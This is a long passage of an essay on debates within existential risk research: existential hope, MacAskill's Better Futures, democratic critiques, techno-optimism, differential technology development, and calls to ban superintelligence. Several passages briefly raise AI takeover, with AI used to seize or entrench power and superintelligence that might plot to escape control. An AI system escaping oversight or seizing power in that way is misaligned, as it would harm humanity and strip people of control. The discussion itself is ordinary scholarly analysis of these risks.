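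Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that keeping humanity's options open is a weak reason to prevent extinction if the future looks bad. The argument is that our wiser descendants could decide not to expand into space, whereas extinction can't be reversed. But most of the suffering Brauner and Grosse-Holz fear would occur in futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would not use the option well. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* makes the same point. It recommends spending some effort on improving the future humanity will have if it survives, and does not conclude that anyone should try to make extinction more likely.

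Brauner and Grosse-Holz rely more on what might happen without humans. Another species, extraterrestrials or an uncontrolled AI might fill the same space and treat other beings worse. There may also be suffering elsewhere in the universe that humans could relieve. Overall, they judge that efforts to prevent extinction range from neutral on some moral views to extremely positive on others. Their argument is cautiously hopeful, but it still depends on guesses about what beings who don't yet exist will be like.

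### Reasons that do not require a good future

Sentience Institute, a research group that studies moral concern for animals and artificial minds, says that prioritizing extinction risk depends on assuming that human survival and expansion would be highly positive. This is true of the case for putting prevention ahead of nearly everything else, but some reasons for preventing catastrophe don't require that assumption.

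The most obvious reason to prevent a catastrophe is that people alive today would die. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* considers the view that improving people's lives matters, while creating new happy people matters little or not at all. On this view, extinction would still mean 7.6 billion premature deaths (the world population when the essay appeared), and even fairly small reductions in the risk could be worth their cost. Shulman and Thornley's calculation for living Americans is also based on the deaths of people alive today.

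Many catastrophes would also leave survivors. A nuclear war that killed half of humanity would cause terrible suffering without ending future suffering, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz warn that civilisation might recover in a worse form. People who care most about reducing suffering therefore have a strong reason to prevent such a war. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that efforts to prevent extinction often promote peace and cooperation between countries, which would make many other bad outcomes less likely.

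These reasons favour some kinds of prevention over others. Vaccines, safer laboratories and arms control protect people alive now. A refuge that allows a few thousand people to rebuild civilisation saves hardly anyone alive today, and Shulman and Thornley count refuges among the goods that mainly benefit the distant future. Someone who expects that future to be bad should still fund vaccines but may see no reason to fund a refuge.

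These reasons are not enough for everyone, however. Someone who adds up all future happiness and suffering, and is confident that the suffering is far greater, may think that avoiding it outweighs even the deaths of eight billion people. To support prevention, they would need to accept that living people have claims that such a sum can't override, or be much less confident about the distant future.

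## Should the research aim for very good futures, and who decides what they are?

Preventing a catastrophe keeps people alive but does little to determine what kind of world they build. Some researchers think the field should also look for ways to make the future much better, which partly answers the charge of pessimism. Other critics make the opposite complaint, that existential risk research already has a utopia built into it that most of humanity never chose.

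### From lost potential to existential hope

The idea of existential hope came out of an attempt to refine the definition of existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, first consider counting only extinction. This definition is easy to understand, but it can date the catastrophe to the wrong moment. They imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth, uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, and lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. The eruption causes the extinction, but most of the damage was done when the regime took over, because after that something was bound to wipe out humanity eventually.

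Bostrom's definition covers this case because it includes the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. It works less well if there is a slight chance of escape. If we don't count the takeover as an existential catastrophe, we leave out just the kind of event we should try to avoid. If we do, and people later escape and recover, then the loss was not permanent after all. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential comes in degrees. They propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, where "value" means whatever we care about.

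Suppose a free world has a 90% chance of reaching a future worth 100 and a 10% chance of reaching one worth nothing, so its expected value is 90. A global tyranny then takes over and cuts the chance of the good future to 10%. The expected value falls to 10, a loss of about 89%, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe even though people might still escape. If the regime later makes escape impossible, the expected value falls to zero, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count as a second existential catastrophe.

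Now suppose that people overthrow the regime instead, and the chance of the good future goes back up from 10% to 90%, raising the expected value from 10 to 90. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly increases expected value an existential eucatastrophe. J. R. R. Tolkien coined the word "eucatastrophe" for the sudden turn for the better near the end of a fairy tale. An existential hope is the chance of an existential eucatastrophe.

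We can use the same numbers to estimate what such a hope could be worth. If overthrowing the regime is the only route to a good future, its subjects must have about an 11% chance of succeeding, since 11% of 90 is roughly 10. Raising that chance by ten percentage points would add 9 to the expected value, nearly doubling it.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the Earth has probably seen at least one existential eucatastrophe, the origin of life. The rise of multicellular life and the rise of intelligence may also qualify, if they were not inevitable. More generally, Cotton-Barratt and Ord count getting past any "great filter" as an existential eucatastrophe. The economist Robin Hanson uses that term for a very unlikely step between dead matter and a civilisation that spreads through space.

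They admit that the idea is in some ways not new. Bostrom's definition compares humanity with the best it could achieve, so missing a eucatastrophe already counts as a catastrophe. But people find it easier to think about events than about things that fail to happen. If life never starts on a planet where it could have, for example, it would be odd to call that a disaster lasting billions of years.

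### How useful is the mirror image?

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, examines these definitions more closely and mostly sides with expected value. In the example above, the best possible future is worth 100 before, during and after the tyranny. If humanity's potential means the value of the best future still possible, then the tyranny doesn't reduce it. Greaves rejects this reading with the case of a dictatorship that people have only a 1% chance of overthrowing. She also considers defining potential as what we could expect if humanity took the best possible course of action. That would leave out many of the scenarios that worry people, since under a permanent tyranny we expect humanity not to take that course.

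Expected value depends on which probabilities we use. Greaves notes that a bad day could make someone massively more pessimistic about humanity's prospects without being an existential catastrophe. Well-founded bad news isn't one either. She imagines a dictatorship that powerful AI has made permanent, whose subjects still reasonably hope to overthrow it. When they learn that they can't, their estimate of the future's value collapses, but the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over. She therefore prefers a definition based on what an event would bring about, not on what it would merely be evidence for. By the same reasoning, learning that a large asteroid will miss the Earth is good news but not a eucatastrophe.

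Greaves is more doubtful about how useful the idea of a eucatastrophe will be in practice. She adds the Industrial Revolution to the list of past candidates, and suggests space settlement, human enhancement and "friendly" advanced AI as future ones. But pursuing one only makes sense if it is plausible and people can make it more likely at a reasonable cost. She leaves open how many such opportunities exist.

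Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that some people already pursue existential hope by trying to make the world well prepared for whatever comes. Greaves finds the connection between preparedness and existential hope obscure. If what comes is more danger, preparing for it is a way of reducing existential risk.

She also shows that the two aims often coincide. Suppose again that a free world has an expected value of 90 and a tyranny 10, but nobody knows yet which one humanity will get.

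| Chance of a free world | Expected value now | Change if freedom is secured | Change if tyranny takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | +76 | −4 |
| 50% | 50 | +40 | −40 |
| 95% | 86 | +4 | −76 |

When the chance of freedom is 50%, securing it is a eucatastrophe and losing it is a catastrophe, so anything that makes freedom more likely both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope. Reducing risk and increasing hope differ only when freedom is very likely or very unlikely. If freedom is already 95% likely, only losing it would be a huge change, and if it is 5% likely, only securing it would be.

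Whether a project is about risk or hope therefore depends largely on what one expects to happen by default. If two people do the same work to prevent tyranny, the one who expects tyranny has the better claim to be working on existential hope. So describing work as hopeful doesn't show that the person doing it is optimistic.

### Surviving and flourishing

The philosopher William MacAskill makes a stronger claim, that improving the future we get if we survive may matter even more than survival. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the first in a series of essays published by the research organisation Forethought, he divides the problem into Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving is the probability that we avoid a future with almost no value. Flourishing is how good we should expect the future to be if we do avoid one, measured as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future. The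 expected value of the future is roughly the product of the two.

MacAskill illustrates this with numbers that he says are close to his own views. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and the future after that will be 10% as good as it could be, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Guaranteeing survival would raise this to 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Guaranteeing the best feasible future if we survive would raise it to 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Even raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as guaranteeing survival.

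If S is the chance of survival and F is the level of Flourishing, perfect Flourishing adds S(1 − F) and perfect survival adds F(1 − S). The table compares these gains for different values of S and F. The first four pairs come from MacAskill's essay and its supplement, Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025). I added the last two for contrast, using the same formula.

| Survival (S) | Flourishing (F) | Gain from perfect flourishing, relative to perfect survival |
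|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 times |
| 95% | 5% | 361 times |
| 80% | 10% | 36 times |
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 times |
| 80% | 90% | 0.4 times |
| 10% | 50% | 0.1 times |

Flourishing offers the larger gain whenever S is greater than F, so the argument depends on some optimism about survival. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), the post that launched the series, MacAskill says the argument doesn't work for people who think doom is very likely.

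The argument also depends on the future falling far short of its best. Such a future could still be wonderful, though the assumption sounds pessimistic. MacAskill points out that medieval peasants dreamed of Cockaigne, a land where people stayed young and ate as much as they liked. They would probably think that people in rich countries today live there, yet these countries are very far from perfect. He thinks that what we would call utopia could similarly be a small fraction of what is possible. Someone who thinks that a world without poverty, cruelty or disease would be nearly as good as it gets should put F much higher, and may conclude that survival matters more.

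Forethought adds that saving the world may be worth less than it seems, because worlds that need saving tend to be badly run. Suppose the world is equally likely to be in a good state or a bad one. In the good state, Flourishing is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. In the bad state, Flourishing is 1% and the risk is 38%. On average, Flourishing is 10% and the risk is 20%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world was in the bad state, so expected Flourishing falls to 1.9%, and preventing the catastrophe would be worth about a fifth of what the averages suggest.

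### Can anyone make the future flourish?

If nobody can close the gap between the likely future and the best one, its size is no reason to work on it. MacAskill calls this problem of tractability the strongest argument against his view, so he claims only that flourishing is "in the same ballpark" as survival.

Forethought gives several reasons for doubt. Most people want to avoid dying in a disaster, so campaigners may only need to convince them that the danger is real. Far fewer people care whether distant generations make a subtle moral mistake, and some will oppose changes that leave them worse off now, such as giving legal rights to AI systems. A single company or charity can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but rules for governing space or making collective decisions usually need laws, and often treaties. The work could also take years to have an effect, by which time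 the most important choices may already have been made.

The main hopeful evidence comes from the recent past. MacAskill says that preventing pandemics and making AI safe looked incredibly intractable a decade ago, and that concerted effort made both tractable. Forethought points to the dozens of organisations people can now work for or donate to. A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter asked whether this had made anyone safer. Having more organisations helps people work on a problem, but it doesn't show that the danger has fallen.

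Forethought estimates that flourishing is a problem about 100 times as large as survival. It also thinks flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these two factors roughly cancel out. Taken literally, the estimates would make flourishing about 100 times as good a cause, a much stronger conclusion than "the same ballpark". The weaker conclusion is easier to defend, because a guess about tractability could easily be wrong by a factor of 100.

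The neglect may have less to do with people's priorities than Forethought supposes. Forethought argues that people have a large unmet desire to avoid catastrophe and will spend money on preventing it once they see the danger. In a comment on MacAskill's post, a reader replied that ordinary people spend more on their local sports teams than on research into ageing, even though ageing kills nearly everyone who doesn't die of something else first. If people are that bad at acting on their wish to live, preventing catastrophe could stay neglected too.

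Another objection is that people can't predict the effects of their actions well enough. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* gives the example of a space treaty, which might seem like progress if signed now but could be a mistake if more advanced AI would later have helped people write a better one. The same essay objects that the series pays too little attention to futures that are worse than nothing, such as one in which humanity spreads suffering wildlife across the universe. Forethought's model assumes that the expected value of survival is positive. MacAskill says the series focuses on making good futures better, though he thinks we should take the risk of vast suffering seriously.

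One commenter favoured MacAskill's approach because survival is good only if the future is good, whereas promoting flourishing seems good either way. Another replied that this advantage disappears once someone proposes a specific policy. For example, giving rights to digital beings might protect them from terrible treatment, but they could soon outnumber and disempower humans. "Stop humanity from going extinct" is at least a clear aim. MacAskill accepted that any particular attempt to promote flourishing might be much less reliably good than the goal sounds.

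### What a hopeful framing changes in practice

Aiming for a good future adds problems to the research agenda. MacAskill's additions include preventing small groups from using AI to seize power, deciding what values AI systems should have, and working out who should own resources in space. Forethought suggests starting with early versions of these problems. For example, states will soon have to decide who may mine asteroids, and those decisions could set a precedent for dividing up other solar systems later.

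Much of this agenda still consists of preventing bad outcomes, such as a coup, but researchers now also have to ask what they are trying to achieve. Several organisations have tried to get people to imagine good futures in detail. In 2022, the Future of Life Institute held a worldbuilding contest in which entrants had to describe a hopeful but plausible world in 2045 where artificial general intelligence already existed, explain how the world got there, and write stories about daily life in it. Through its Existential Hope programme, the Foresight Institute asks scientists and other thinkers which futures they would like to see. SJ Beard, who wrote the history of the field with Torres, published a book about existential hope in 2025.

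Detailed visions of the future are useful partly because people can notice their mistakes. A vague promise of a great future is hard to argue with, but readers of a story about an ordinary day in 2045 can ask who does the cleaning and who can vote. However, people who enter a contest about the future are not representative of humanity, and an imagined world can be attractive even if no one knows how to reach it.

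MacAskill avoids describing an ideal world. He admits that trying to make the future better can seem "creepily Utopian", and that some utopian movements of the twentieth century did extraordinary harm. He thinks we have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like, so committing to one now would be a great mistake. He recommends aiming instead for what he calls viatopia, a state from which society can steer towards a near-best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. He suggests that in a viatopia existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions through careful reflection.

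### A utopia inside the definition

Critics on the other side think the field has been too hopeful from the start. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) call what they see as the field's original and most influential framework the "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism holds that we should maximise total well-being, including by creating more happy people. Strong longtermism holds that, in some situations at least, we ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the distant future. Together, the three beliefs suggest that a technologically advanced future could contain enormous value, and that failing to reach it would be an existential catastrophe.

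Cremer and Kemp see the ideal most clearly in a 2013 paper by Bostrom. He counted it as an existential catastrophe if humanity never reached "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. On this view, if humanity lived equitably and sustainably on Earth for a billion years but its technology never advanced much further, that would be an existential catastrophe, as would a nuclear war that killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would consider these outcomes comparable.

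The later definitions by Ord and Cotton-Barratt are stated in terms of humanity's potential or expected value, without naming a particular ideal. Readers must therefore supply their own idea of what is valuable before they can use the definitions. Suppose that humanity permanently gives up on settling space and stays on a peaceful, prosperous Earth. A person who values that life at 90, and the best future in space at 100, thinks humanity has lost a tenth of what it could have had. A person who values the future in space at 10,000 thinks it has lost over 99%. Even if they agreed on every fact and probability, only the second would call the decision an existential catastrophe.

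Cremer and Kemp argue that neutral wording can make a researcher's values harder to see. Bostrom stated his transhumanist values openly, so a reader who doesn't share them can allow for that. When a researcher writes only of "potential", readers and even the researcher may not notice the assumptions behind the word. Cremer and Kemp give the example of Ord's book *The Precipice*, which counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe. Someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality may not have to agree.

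Cremer and Kemp also object to Ord's plan to reduce existential risk to a very low level first, and then hold a "long reflection" in which humanity decides what its potential is. To know that the risk is low, people must already have some idea of which futures would be catastrophes. The same objection applies to viatopia, which MacAskill describes as probably having very low existential risk. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge, as a partial answer, that almost everyone would want to avoid some outcomes, such as a nuclear winter. People can work to prevent those before they agree about the rest.

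Cremer and Kemp argue that the techno-utopian ideal is unusual. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their outcomes. Only some of those will be total utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of respondents were men. These figures show that the ideal's committed supporters are few and not very diverse. They don't show how many other people would accept some of it if asked, and Cremer and Kemp say that nobody knows. Cremer and Kemp also stress that an unpopular view can be true, but they think it is risky for a field that claims to speak for humanity to rely on one.

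*Endgame Philosophy*, by Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, makes a similar complaint about maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of an "okay outcome". The rule is less modest than it sounds, because Bostrom also counts it as an existential failure if humanity never becomes posthuman. Schuster and Woods sum up his position as "To just be okay is not okay". They object that it turns a possible future into an obligation, and makes people who would be content to stay human guilty of failing to meet it.

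Schuster and Woods also use Bostrom's own definition against him. He classes genocide as a local disaster, but they think it permanently limits what humanity can be, because those who commit it are trying to remove some ways of being human from the world for ever. Whether it does so "drastically", as the definition requires, depends on what we count. The loss of one culture barely affects humanity's potential if that mainly means how many happy people will ever live, but if it includes the variety of languages, customs and forms of life, history already contains many irreversible losses. The Potawatomi scholar Kyle Whyte, whom they cite, observes that Indigenous peoples have already endured many of the hardships that other people dread from climate change, including ecosystem collapse and forced relocation.

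Variety is also a problem for the view that the best future is the one with the most well-being. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* compares two futures with the same number of people. In the first, they live rich and varied lives. In the second, a designer has worked out which life has the most well-being, and everyone lives an identical copy of it. Most people would much prefer the first, but someone who cares only about total well-being should prefer the second, or at least think it no worse. The institute reports that MacAskill has become troubled by this implication. His ideas about the best future are evidently still changing, which supports his advice not to commit to one.

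### When the promise excuses the means

A disputed ideal does more damage if people use it to justify harming others. Anyone who thinks a small chance of a vast reward outweighs almost any harm to people alive now may come to see ordinary limits on power as obstacles.

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that this is already happening with AI. Their acronym stands for seven overlapping movements, from transhumanism to longtermism, which they trace to twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, promising that artificial general intelligence will make a utopia possible helps to justify the race to build it, and draws attention away from the people AI systems harm today. Torres used to share some of the outlook they criticize. *Endgame Philosophy* quotes Torres's earlier definition of an existential risk as anything that would permanently stop humanity from using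 a large part of the universe's resources to create astronomical amounts of what we value.

The history of an idea does not show whether it is true, and people in these movements disagree about many things, including whether anyone should build such an AI. The argument's claim about motives is easier to test. Companies also build AI for money and prestige, so for that claim to hold, the belief in utopia would have to make a difference beyond those motives.

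Cremer and Kemp are more concerned about governments. They use the term "response risk" for the harm that comes from attempts to reduce a risk. Governments have often claimed emergency powers in response to a threat and then kept them. The Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, allowed the authorities to detain some migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them. Cremer and Kemp worry that governments could use the threat of extinction to justify even more extreme measures.

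Cremer and Kemp see a warning in Bostrom's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which discusses extreme surveillance and policing as a way to stop anyone from using a catastrophic technology. In the first version of their paper (2021), they argue that people may well take this as a proposal rather than a thought experiment, because Bostrom published it in a policy journal and promoted it in a TED talk.

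A government could build the same surveillance system out of fear, without any utopian hopes, and voters who have never heard of transhumanism might support it. Hope for a good future can be a reason to refuse such a system, as in MacAskill and Assadi's example of a world government that removes a small risk of extinction but makes the future worse. But this hope is weak protection, because anyone who thinks surveillance would do little damage to the future can use the same reasoning to support it.

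### Who decides?

Both sides agree that nobody should impose a single vision of the future on everyone else. MacAskill wants many moral views to flourish and many futures to remain possible, and Cremer and Kemp want the field to include a wider range of people and assumptions. But keeping every future open is impossible. Cremer and Kemp point out that transhumanists see a risk in slowing technology down, while other people see a risk in speeding it up. Any policy will therefore please one group more than the other.

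Cremer and Kemp's main remedy is democracy. They want researchers to state their moral assumptions openly and the public to help decide which risks are worth taking. They recommend deliberation as well as surveys, partly because survey answers about future generations depend heavily on how researchers phrase the question. Their case is strongest for policies that would endanger everyone or place everyone under surveillance, since the people affected have an obvious claim to be consulted.

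Future people, animals and artificial minds cannot vote, and this weakness of democracy matters more in choosing which futures to aim for than in most of politics. Forethought expects some of the most important measures for a good future to be unpopular because they would benefit others but leave people alive now worse off. If so, voters may reject them. A committee of philosophers would be no safer, since its members would also have interests and blind spots, and the public would find it harder to remove them.

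The other remedy is to study disasters separately from what makes a future good. Cremer and Kemp suggest dividing the field into four parts. Two would be mainly scientific, covering how likely global catastrophes are and how they could lead to human extinction. The other two would be mainly philosophical, covering whether and why extinction would be bad, and how different kinds of society compare. A scientist could then estimate the chance that a pandemic will kill everyone without first deciding whether humanity should settle other planets. The press often reports Ord's 1 in 6 as the chance of extinction, although the figure also covers other existential catastrophes, and dividing the field might prevent this mistake.

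Greaves considers definitions of existential catastrophe that avoid value judgements, but is not convinced that the field needs one. The only existing ones are about extinction, so they leave out permanent tyranny, which many people fear just as much. She suggests that researchers can use an evaluative concept to identify which events matter, and study those events in more neutral terms. A researcher could investigate how a regime might use AI to stay in power for ever without settling exactly how bad that would be.

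Values would still affect which questions researchers chose to ask and which precautions they recommended. Cremer and Kemp accept this and say that risk analysis will always be partly subjective. As a first step, they propose listing the dystopias that most moral views reject, which they expect to be easier than agreeing on humanity's potential. If they are right, researchers have a reason other than pessimism to concentrate on catastrophes. People with very different hopes for the future can still agree on avoiding a nuclear winter or a permanent tyranny.

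## Is existential risk research opposed to technology?

Many of the catastrophes that worry existential risk researchers would come from technologies that other people badly want. A researcher who asks to delay one of these technologies can look like an opponent of progress. The field's founders were enthusiastic about nanotechnology and machine intelligence, but this doesn't prove that researchers in the field still welcome new technology.

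### The deaths that delay causes

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen wrote that society had suffered a "mass demoralization campaign for six decades" against technology and life. "Existential risk" comes first in his list of the campaign's names, which also includes "sustainability" and "social responsibility". He added that his enemies were bad ideas, not bad people.

The manifesto also argues that because AI could save many lives, slowing it down will cause deaths. In a passage collected by the website AI for Less Suffering, Andreessen calls the deaths that AI would have prevented, had it existed, "a form of murder". This goes too far. A drug regulator who asks for another year of trials does not murder the patients who die that year. If that were murder, a company that released a dangerous drug too early would be guilty of it too. Still, people do die of diseases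 that faster research would have cured, and they are easy to overlook because nobody can tell who they are.

Andreessen also argues that caution has done great harm before. He claims that the precautionary principle, which advises against anything not yet shown to be safe, was invented to hold back nuclear power. Historians usually trace the principle to West German policy on air pollution in the 1970s, so his account of its origin is doubtful. Nuclear power still supports his argument about harm, because countries that burned coal because they feared reactors chose the more dangerous option. Coal has killed far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power has, mainly by polluting the air.

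The physicist David Deutsch, whom Andreessen lists among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, gives a more general argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He holds that people can achieve anything the laws of nature allow, with the right knowledge. On this view, a disease keeps killing people because nobody yet knows how to stop it. Deutsch concludes that all evils come from insufficient knowledge, which he calls the principle of optimism. He isn't predicting that things will go well, since people may not find the knowledge in time. But if he is right, halting progress is very dangerous. Unforeseen disasters will come whether or not we invent anything, and a society that has stopped learning will eventually meet one it can't handle.

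In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker also argues that technology has made our era uniquely safe in one sense, because it offers possible defenses against natural hazards that our ancestors could do nothing about. Astronomers can track asteroids, and engineers could push a dangerous one off course. He mentions a NASA idea for pumping water into a supervolcano to draw off its heat. NASA later tested part of the asteroid plan by crashing a spacecraft into a small asteroid in 2022, which shortened the asteroid's orbit around a larger one by about half an hour.

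This protection matters more in the long run than it does this century. Natural hazards make up less than a thousandth of Ord's estimate of the total risk, so removing them would barely change it. But if natural risk stayed at his figure of 1 in 10,000 per century, humanity could expect a natural catastrophe within about a million years and would need technology to last longer.

Deutsch's argument doesn't account for the order in which people gain knowledge. People who learn how to make a plague before they learn how to stop one know more but are in greater danger. Deutsch partly allows for this. He argues that an innovation can do only finite harm unless it ends the growth of knowledge, and human extinction would end it.

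Andreessen's accusation also fits some of his targets better than others. He says the campaign against technology has lasted six decades, which would mean it began around 1963, almost forty years before Bostrom's founding paper on existential risk. The Future of Humanity Institute has even suggested that Paul Ehrlich and the Club of Rome, who alarmed many people around 1970 with warnings about population and resources, made overconfident predictions of catastrophe.

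Some readers thought the manifesto itself was gloomy. Fortune (2023) described it as largely an attack on Andreessen's ideological opponents, and Pixel Envy's *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* found a "deeply pessimistic worldview" in its details. These judgements of its tone do not address his point about the harm of delay.

### Five reasons against stopping technology

The Future of Humanity Institute considers whether people should stop technological progress because technology carries existential risk. Its answer is no, for five reasons:

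1. Some technologies reduce the risks that come from nature or from other technologies.
2. A permanent failure to develop advanced technology would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity can't realise its full potential without it.
3. People sometimes have good reasons to do things that don't minimise existential risk.
4. Even a great effort to halt progress would probably fail, and the disruption or conflict it caused could easily make the total risk higher. So could a decision by one side to give up a technology while others kept it.
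5. There are more cost-effective ways to reduce the risk.

Only the first two are favourable to technology. Someone who hated technology could accept the last two and conclude that fighting it was a waste of effort.

The second reason is the most important because it puts the permanent loss of technological progress in the same class as extinction, which an opponent of technology could hardly believe. But it depends on a view of human potential that many people reject, and it applies only if the loss is permanent. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years, a century's delay is one ten-millionth of that time. Someone who thinks on that scale can sincerely want humanity to have every possible technology and still not mind waiting a hundred years for it.

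Andreessen objects that people would die waiting for delayed technology. Under the institute's second reason, their deaths carry almost no weight. Its third reason allows them to count, but the institute doesn't explain how much. So the institute has a good answer to the charge that the field wants to end progress, but is less convincing on whether the field is too willing to delay it.

The institute also thinks it makes sense to try to stop or delay some technologies, such as biological weapons. Governments banned these in a 1972 treaty, which was narrow enough that the rest of biology still flourished. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme.

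### Changing the order of inventions

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect us from other technologies. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people could influence which technologies came first. In biology, he wanted to promote vaccines, protective equipment, sensors and diagnostic tests, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

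Far-UVC lamps are an example of a protective technology. They give off a kind of ultraviolet light that kills airborne germs and appears, at suitable doses, to be safe for people in the room. Suppose, at the present pace of research, someone will be able to engineer a pandemic pathogen in ten years, and the lamps will be ready for every public building in fifteen. People would face the pathogen without the lamps for five years. The table compares some ways of changing this.

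| Policy | Pathogen possible | Lamps ready | Years without defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Year 10 | Year 15 | 5 |
| All research at half speed | Year 20 | Year 30 | 10 |
| All research at double speed | Year 5 | Year 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Lamps five years sooner | Year 10 | Year 10 | 0 |
| Pathogen five years later | Year 15 | Year 15 | 0 |

Slowing down all research postpones the danger but doubles the time people are exposed to it. Speeding up all research shortens that time, which supports the techno-optimists' case, but some defences depend on more than research. Suppose the lamps also need new building regulations that take twelve years to pass, however fast research moves. Doubling the speed of research would then lengthen the dangerous period from five years to seven, because the pathogen would arrive in year 5 and the regulations in year 12. Changing the relative timing of the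 two technologies avoids both problems.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) turned Bostrom's idea into the principle that governments, companies and research funders should favour technologies that make a dangerous technology safer, defend against it or replace it. For example, software can check orders for synthetic DNA against the genes of known pathogens, lamps can clean the air if someone makes a pathogen anyway, and solar panels can replace coal. Governments already follow this principle when they subsidise clean energy, and few people would call those subsidies anti-technology.

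Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a similar policy called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023), which was partly a response to Andreessen. He agrees that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does harm, but he thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. He particularly wants defences that don't require a powerful central authority, such as clean indoor air, secure software, and tools that let the public check misleading claims. He differs in this from people who would rely on mass surveillance to prevent a catastrophe.

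In an update, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin considered what to do if AI moved too quickly for defences to keep up. He preferred to start by making companies and users legally liable for harm. If that was not enough, he would favour a way to sharply cut the world's available computing power for a year or two. His plan is mostly about building things faster, but it allows for a temporary slowdown.

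### Telling protection from danger

Differential development requires telling protective technologies from dangerous ones, preferably before anyone has built them, which can be very hard. In 2001, Australian scientists reported that while trying to make a virus that would sterilise mice, a serious farm pest, they had accidentally made a form of mousepox that killed even many vaccinated mice. Ord fears that even asteroid deflection, which Pinker praises, could become a weapon.

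Software can be even easier to misuse. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina and colleagues (2022) reversed the goal of a program that normally steers chemists away from toxic molecules. In less than six hours, the program generated 40,000 candidate molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers did not make any of them, which would have been much harder than designing them.

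Bostrom's 2002 paper also included superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, among the technologies worth having early. He knew it would be dangerous, but thought that humanity would have to face this danger eventually and that a superintelligence could help with other dangers. In particular, it could shorten the time between the first dangerous nanotechnology and adequate defences against it. Many existential risk researchers now consider AI the largest risk. If Bostrom's advice was wrong, funders who followed it would have sped up a technology they should have delayed.

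However, equipment with one purpose is usually much easier to classify than general knowledge or general-purpose software. An air filter, for example, can't be used to start a pandemic. Sandbrink and colleagues also argue that changing the order in which technologies are developed can help even after a harmful one has spread. Manufacturers had used chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators for decades before chemists realised that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed to cut the use of these gases, and industry developed substitutes, so people could keep their refrigerators.

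This kind of correction needs time. A society can take several decades to replace a gas that thins the ozone layer, but it may get no second chance with an engineered plague. The more suddenly a technology could do irreversible harm, the more people have to rely on judgements they make in advance, when they know least about it.

### Enthusiasts who want a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have made this kind of judgement about superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers have very little control over what such an AI would pursue, and that most goals it might have would be disastrous for humans. They want governments to ban superintelligence.

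They don't feel this way about most inventions. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, part of the book's online supplement, they describe themselves as much more optimistic than the average person about nuclear power, genetic engineering, nanotechnology, drug development and many other technologies. They are also somewhat less worried than most people about nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios. They expect the future will probably be wonderful for everyone if humanity avoids wiping itself out.

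Yudkowsky and Soares are not pessimists about technology in general. They think superintelligence is a special case because other technologies don't think for themselves, plot to escape or build even more powerful technologies.

But their enthusiasm for other inventions doesn't show that they are right about this one. Many people who campaigned against nuclear power also thought it was a special case, because of its links to the bomb and the long life of its waste. They could have sincerely praised antibiotics and railways while opposing a technology that would have saved lives. We have to examine the reasons for an exception to find out whether it is justified.

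This exception is also unusually large, because a superintelligence might invent new drugs, reactors and spacecraft much faster than people can. If so, someone who supports every technology except superintelligence gives up, or at least postpones, many of the others. Techno-optimists can reasonably object that this comes close to opposing progress in practice, even if nobody intends it to.

Yudkowsky and Soares have two answers to the objection that banning superintelligence would deprive people of new drugs. They think superintelligence would probably kill everyone, so nobody would be left to benefit from the drugs. They also don't want to give it up forever, because they think that with much more time, humanity could get into a good position to build it safely. The first answer depends on their very high estimate of the risk. Someone who thought the risk was tiny would see the same ban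 as a disaster for medicine, but could still agree with them about technology in general.

A ban could also last longer than its supporters want. On the Future of Humanity Institute's view, a permanent ban would itself be an existential catastrophe if humanity couldn't reach its potential without superintelligence. A supporter who takes the institute's second reason seriously should therefore be able to explain what would have to happen before the ban could end.

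### Hope from a company that builds AI

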